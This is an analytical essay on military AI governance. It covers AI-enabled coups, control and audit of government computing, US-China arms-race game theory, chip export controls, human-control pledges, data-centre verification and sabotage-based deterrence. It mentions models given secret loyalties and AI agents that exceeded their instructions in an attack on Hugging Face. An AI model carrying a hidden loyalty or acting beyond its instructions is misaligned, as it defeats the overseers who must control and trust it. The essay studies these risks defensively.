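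Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which might remain when armed forces buy the model. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who might resist.

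The number of people involved matters because each of them might expose the plot. Suppose that every participant has a 1% chance of doing so, independent of the others. With n participants:

chance that nobody exposes the plot = 0.99^n

A plot involving ten people has about a 90% chance of staying secret. With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI agents could do the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, the plot would need only ten people, and its chance of staying secret would rise to about 90%.

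Real soldiers don't decide independently, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so a small group can succeed by persuading everyone else that it has already won. The need for many helpers has therefore always given less protection than the calculation suggests. But soldiers who wait to see who is winning can still change sides, as some did in Moscow, whereas a thousand copies of a loyal program would not.

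Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. AI companies and governments would agree that their systems must not help anyone seize power, and would train and test them accordingly. Auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. More than one institution would have access to the most capable models, and outsiders would know more about what the models can do. Armed forces would require their AI to follow the law, and would not let a few people control too much of it.

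The requirement to follow the law is hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon wants. A model that refuses illegal orders will occasionally refuse a legal one by mistake, and the appeals court accepted refusals by Claude as evidence of a risk to national security. The White House memorandum calls for AI that is both lawful and "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue their objectives, but it doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. As a compromise, Congress could set a short list of forbidden tasks, such as altering the system's own records or planning an attack on a legislature. Testers could check in advance whether a model refuses these tasks, and the list would cause fewer mistaken refusals than asking the model to judge the legality of every order.

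Many people would reply that the armed forces already have strong protections. American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution and must disobey clearly illegal orders, and the law restricts the use of federal troops as police. The forces are split into several services with their own commanders, and state governors normally control the National Guard. This reply is convincing for now, because armed forces still need thousands of people to fuel aircraft, load weapons and guard buildings, and no AI agent can replace them.

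It is less convincing as a guide to the future. A legal duty to disobey unlawful orders restrains a government only if someone in the chain of command can refuse. If software takes over a soldier's job, the duty disappears unless someone has built it into the software. The division into services would also offer less protection if all of them ran the same model on one pool of computers under one set of administrators, which is roughly what the AI Arsenal plan would create.

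Another reply is that concentrating computing power in private hands is worse. A few American companies probably own most of the world's AI computing power, and their executives don't answer to voters or congressional appropriators. Davidson and colleagues share this concern, since their argument covers the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. But companies have no armies, and governments can arrest their executives. Governments, in turn, depend on companies for their best models. The danger seems greatest if one group controls both an army and the best models, so it may be worth keeping the two sides dependent on each other, even though this frustrates both.

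Nobody can say how likely such a coup is, because the argument mostly concerns AI systems more capable than today's and no coup of this kind has ever happened. But the mechanism is plausible, and several of the safeguards, such as buying from more than one supplier and keeping reliable records, would be useful even without this risk.

### Who should own the machines?

A state can own its computers, as it does at the weapons laboratories, or rent them from a company. It can also share a machine, so that no single institution controls who may use it and for what. Shared control is rare. Several national computing centres serve both soldiers and civilian scientists, but one administrator usually decides who gets access.

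| | Government-owned | Company-owned | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Inspectors and Congress can demand records, but much is secret | Contracts and courts apply, but many records are private | Each partner can check the others, or blame them |
| Security | Easy to cut off from outside networks, but often slow to get updates | Large security teams, but also more customers and staff | More people with access, so more ways in |
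| Misuse | Few outsiders would notice | The company may object, or misuse the machine itself | One partner can block another |

Suppose an official wants to search millions of citizens' phone records without legal authority. If the government owns the machine, its administrators probably work for his department, so they would have to defy a superior to stop him. An inspector general could discover the search afterwards if the records of it were intact. If the government rents the machine from a company and it sits in a classified data centre, the company's staff might see only that the processors were busy. If control were shared, the official would need approval from a partner outside his department, such as a civilian agency or a court, which could refuse.

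Shared control can delay urgent work when the partners disagree, and it increases the risk of leaks because each partner needs people with clearance. No commander would accept an outside veto over missile defence, where the decision takes seconds. For uses like that, Congress could approve the rules in advance, and inspectors could examine the records afterwards. Training a large model or searching a national database takes hours or weeks, so a second approval would cause little delay.

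Ownership may matter less than who controls the accounts and the records of what each user did. A government could rent a machine and still require every large job to leave a record that neither the company nor the military user could change, or it could own a machine and let one office delete records at will. A protected copy of the records could sensibly go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which already audits the Pentagon and has some staff with clearance. Only Congress can remove the GAO's head, so an official who had misused the machine could not suppress the evidence by asking the president to dismiss the auditor.

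## Can rival states limit military computing and its use?

Congress, courts and auditors can restrain one country's armed forces, but a government that restrains its own may fear that its rival will not. In the simplest version of this problem, two states, A and B, each choose whether to build a large AI system for their armed forces or hold back. Each state ranks the outcomes below from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first.

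| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by building (4 instead of 3). If B builds, A still does better by building (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both build and each ends up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. Both have spent money without gaining an advantage over the other, and both now run the risks of machines built in a hurry. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

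The result depends on the payoffs in the table. Suppose each state thinks that a system built in a race could escape its control, and so considers being the only one to build worse than both holding back. The 3s and 4s then change places. If p is the chance that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3p if it holds back and 2 + p if it builds, so it should hold back whenever p is more than a half. Neither state now wants to cheat, and talks and inspections can help by making each more confident that the other will hold back.

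The table also assumes that the states choose only once. If they choose every year, a state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival notices and 2 a year from then on, compared with 3 a year for keeping the agreement. If each state values next year's result at 90% of this year's, a state does worse by cheating if its rival would notice within six years. At 70%, the rival would have to notice within one year. The threat of detection deters cheating only if the rival can still catch up after it notices. If a short lead in AI gave the cheating state lasting dominance, the rival couldn't punish it later.

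It is also not obvious what the states are racing for. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that AI is a large collection of methods, and that it is far from clear what "winning" would mean. A computer that checks ageing warheads may not make anyone less safe, in which case there is no need to negotiate limits on it. Some restraint, such as not automating nuclear launches, can benefit a state whatever its rival does.

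### The Pentagon's case against slowing down

On 23 September 2026, hours before President Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected calls to slow the development of AI. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said, according to MeriTalk. He argued that American technology companies were ahead and that the armed forces should use their lead. He said perhaps 80,000 people in the Pentagon had used any AI before GenAI.mil opened, and up to 2 million people a week were now using it.

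Calls for a slowdown had grown after 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed calls for a slowdown. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. He has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause.

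Stanley's objection concerns the case in which A holds back and B builds. The objection is sound if the first table is right. It applies to Sanders's bill, which would bind only the United States, but not to an agreement under which both countries slow down. Most of what Stanley praised would also survive a slowdown, because Pentagon staff could keep using existing models while companies took longer to develop the next ones.

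The case for a negotiated slowdown is that it could reduce the risks both countries face without either falling behind the other. Developers would have time to find out why agents like those that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their instructions, and armed forces could test officers together with the software before relying on it.

But a pause of equal length may not affect both countries equally. If both stopped training larger models for a year, the country behind could use the time to learn methods that the leader already knows. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, the American lead in the best models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. If so, the United States has less of a lead to lose, but could lose it very quickly. The bigger obstacle to a pause is that neither country would currently know whether the other had stopped.

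### Limits on the supply of chips

A state can try to limit its rival's computing power without an agreement. In 2015, the US Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. The department said they were believed to have used the Tianhe machines for work on nuclear explosives. Intel could no longer supply the chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. In 2021, the department added four more national supercomputing centres to the list, including one in Shenzhen.

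The listing delayed the upgrade, but engineers eventually completed it with Chinese accelerator chips. In 2016, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with Chinese processors. LineShine, the current leader, also uses Chinese processors. The listings therefore did not stop China from building leading simulation machines. They may have encouraged it to develop its own chips, though it already wanted to.

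Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Nvidia's H200 is the best AI chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China developed its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that China was probably "many years behind". Bessent has an interest in presenting the policy as a success, and few orders for the H200 don't show how good the Chinese chips are. But the large American share of the world's AI computing power suggests that the controls have at least made it harder for China to catch up in hardware.

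The controls have had less obvious success with AI models. If The Cipher Brief's figure is right, Chinese developers nearly closed the gap despite the controls, though they might have done so sooner without them. Some also seem to have obtained restricted chips. According to another Cipher Brief article, a House committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its AI at least partly using such chips.

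Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are barred from buying. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop them from renting these chips through data centres in other countries. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

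No good public evidence shows how any of this has affected China's armed forces. They need far fewer chips than a national AI industry and could probably claim scarce ones first, so a shortage would mostly affect civilian companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its own list of Chinese military companies in February, according to The Cipher Brief. That list mainly restricts whom the Pentagon may buy from and doesn't limit how many chips the listed companies can get.

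Export controls also differ from an agreement because they make building harder for one side and require nothing of the other. This gives China little reason to accept further limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September.

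### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia, Britain and France, the other three nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, have made similar commitments, as have India and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

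These promises are believable because leaders rarely want to give up their most important decision. Leaders would probably keep it without a promise, so the promises may not have changed anything. They leave governments free to use AI to interpret warnings and draw up the list of responses. In July 2026, the association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

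In Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly also asked states for their views on military AI. Russia replied that it considers human control an important constraint, but it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. This objection to the wording is fair, though Russia could have proposed a definition. Pakistan supported the principle of human control and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

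In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so this one mainly shows that many countries without nuclear weapons want firmer commitments from those that have them.

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that, outside the UN, the State Department under Biden persuaded more than 50 countries to join a declaration on the military use of AI. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Trump administration has not withdrawn the declaration but seems to pay it little attention.

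### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The first official US-China dialogue on AI under Trump took place during trade talks in September 2026, an unusual setting for a security problem. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi's state visit ended, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Extracts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two announcements are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology.

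The channel could help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might assume Washington had ordered it. American officials could call promptly to explain the mistake, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The Americans would therefore need to offer evidence, such as the agents' records, and might have to reveal how a secret system works.

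The announcement does not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He said they would probably also need technical staff to run the channel (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised much the same questions in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It also asked how quickly a country must report an incident and what happens if it doesn't.

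Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told the business channel CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. He did not say in either version what counts as involvement.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to China's account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention military operations. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted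 that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

If Bessent is right, the new agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional war, where armed forces already use AI every day. But the account of it comes from a television interview with an official from one side, while the 2024 statement has an agreed text. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published a result.

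Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold such talks, but he considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### Verifying the size of data centres

A treaty that limited computing power would need a way to detect cheating, and large data centres are at least hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or very roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat.

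Inspectors can roughly estimate a site's size from its power use, but they can learn little about what it does. El Capitan draws 30 megawatts, about the same as 21,000 H100s, so an observer who knew only the power use could not tell a supercomputer running weapons simulations from a medium-sized AI cluster. A fixed power limit would also weaken as chips improved. If chips did twice as many calculations per unit of energy every two years, the same limit would allow 32 times as much computing after ten years.

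Chip records could help inspectors verify limits on military computing. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so a treaty could require them to record each chip's serial number and buyer. Inspectors would then compare the chips at a site with the register. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they are training. Inspectors would check whether these copies matched the training that the owner had declared.

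The inspectors would only have to check a sample. If a fraction f of the chips had done forbidden work and left a trace of it, and inspectors chose n chips at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If an owner had used 1% of a site's chips to break the rules, inspectors who checked a random sample of 300 would catch the owner about 95% of the time, whether the site had 10,000 chips or a million. But inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. China is replacing American chips with its own, and it controls the records of those chips. American export controls give it another reason to switch.

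Limits would be hardest to verify at classified sites. No government would let a rival's inspectors examine the memory of a computer that simulates its warheads, and the Pentagon wants to put its AI Arsenal in buildings designed to keep spies out. Negotiators partly solved a similar problem in nuclear arms control. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on missiles while covers hid their design. Inspectors could count computer racks in a similar way, but they would not learn what the computers were doing.

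One compromise would be a quota that lets each state keep a fixed amount of computing power in classified buildings, measured by the electricity going in. The treaty's terms would be based on the worst possible use of that computing power. With a quota of 100 megawatts, the United States could run three machines like El Capitan without showing anyone what was on them, but it could not hide an AI cluster of several hundred thousand chips there. Each government would still have to trust that the other had declared all its secret sites, and a cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs only about 7 megawatts, could easily go unnoticed on a large military base.

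Even if inspectors could perfectly verify the size of a country's computers, this would do little to limit what its military uses computers for. A country could train a model openly at a declared site and then copy it to a small computer that ranks targets or controls a missile battery. Limits on size are better suited to preventing one state from building a far more capable AI than anyone else.

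### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't agree on limits, they might still enforce them by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

The argument starts with a state that sees a rival getting close to AI far more capable than any human. The rival might use the AI to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either outcome could be disastrous for the first state, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project. It would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or its power supply. The threat is believable because data centres are large and fragile. If every power knows this, none makes a bid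 for dominance. In the payoff table, sabotage would take away the 4 that a state gets from building alone.

Some readers took this as a call to attack other countries' data centres. The three deny this and say they are describing a situation that "may soon exist". They compare themselves with the analysts who studied mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They think states' ability to sabotage each other can form the basis of a stable arrangement if states maintain it carefully.

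The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on visibility. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, and nuclear explosions were easy to detect. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show whether the model inside has just become much more capable, and a better training method might bring a breakthrough without any new construction. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that reliable observation is harder than the theory assumes. Spies inside an AI company could help, but every improvement in the company's security would leave the rival relying more on guesses.

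It is also unclear what would trigger sabotage. The use of a nuclear weapon is a clear line, but AI improves gradually and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The theory's most useful suggestion is to watch for AI that does AI research without human help, since progress might then become very fast. But companies hand over research tasks a few at a time, and two governments could easily disagree about whether a company had crossed the line. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in 2025 that deterrence can work without perfect information or clear red lines. It did during the Cold War, when both sides were often vague about what they would fight over. That vagueness usually gave leaders a reason to wait, whereas a government that fears permanent defeat may decide that waiting is riskier than acting.

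Escalation is the most serious problem. Under mutual assured destruction, a state carries out its threat only after an enemy has attacked it. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, in peacetime, a rival whose nuclear forces are intact. Suppose a government thinks that the rival's dominance would be as bad as a war. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would succeed, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, and q the chance that sabotage would start a war. Attacking makes sense only if:

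p × s > q

If sabotage works half the time and has a 10% chance of starting a war, the government should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. It would have to estimate all three numbers from poor intelligence. The rival would also have to guess those estimates to judge whether the threat was real.

*Against racing to AGI (2025)* also warns that if companies protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, rivals will be able to threaten them only with a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Better security helps prevent the theft of models, but it would also remove the mildest ways for rivals to carry out their threat.

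Attacks on commercial data centres would be more dangerous if armed forces also used them. If a site trained a company's next model and also processed satellite data for missile warning, a rival state might attack it to stop the training. Officers in the country under attack would see part of their warning system fail and might reasonably conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Governments could lower this risk by keeping warning systems on separate machines in separate places and telling their rivals that they had done so.

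The closest precedent is the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. In 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It slowed the programme without starting a war, which supports the claim that states will use sabotage and can sometimes keep it limited. But it did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the two countries later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so each would have far more reason to hesitate before attacking the other's data centres, and more reason to doubt the other's threats to attack.
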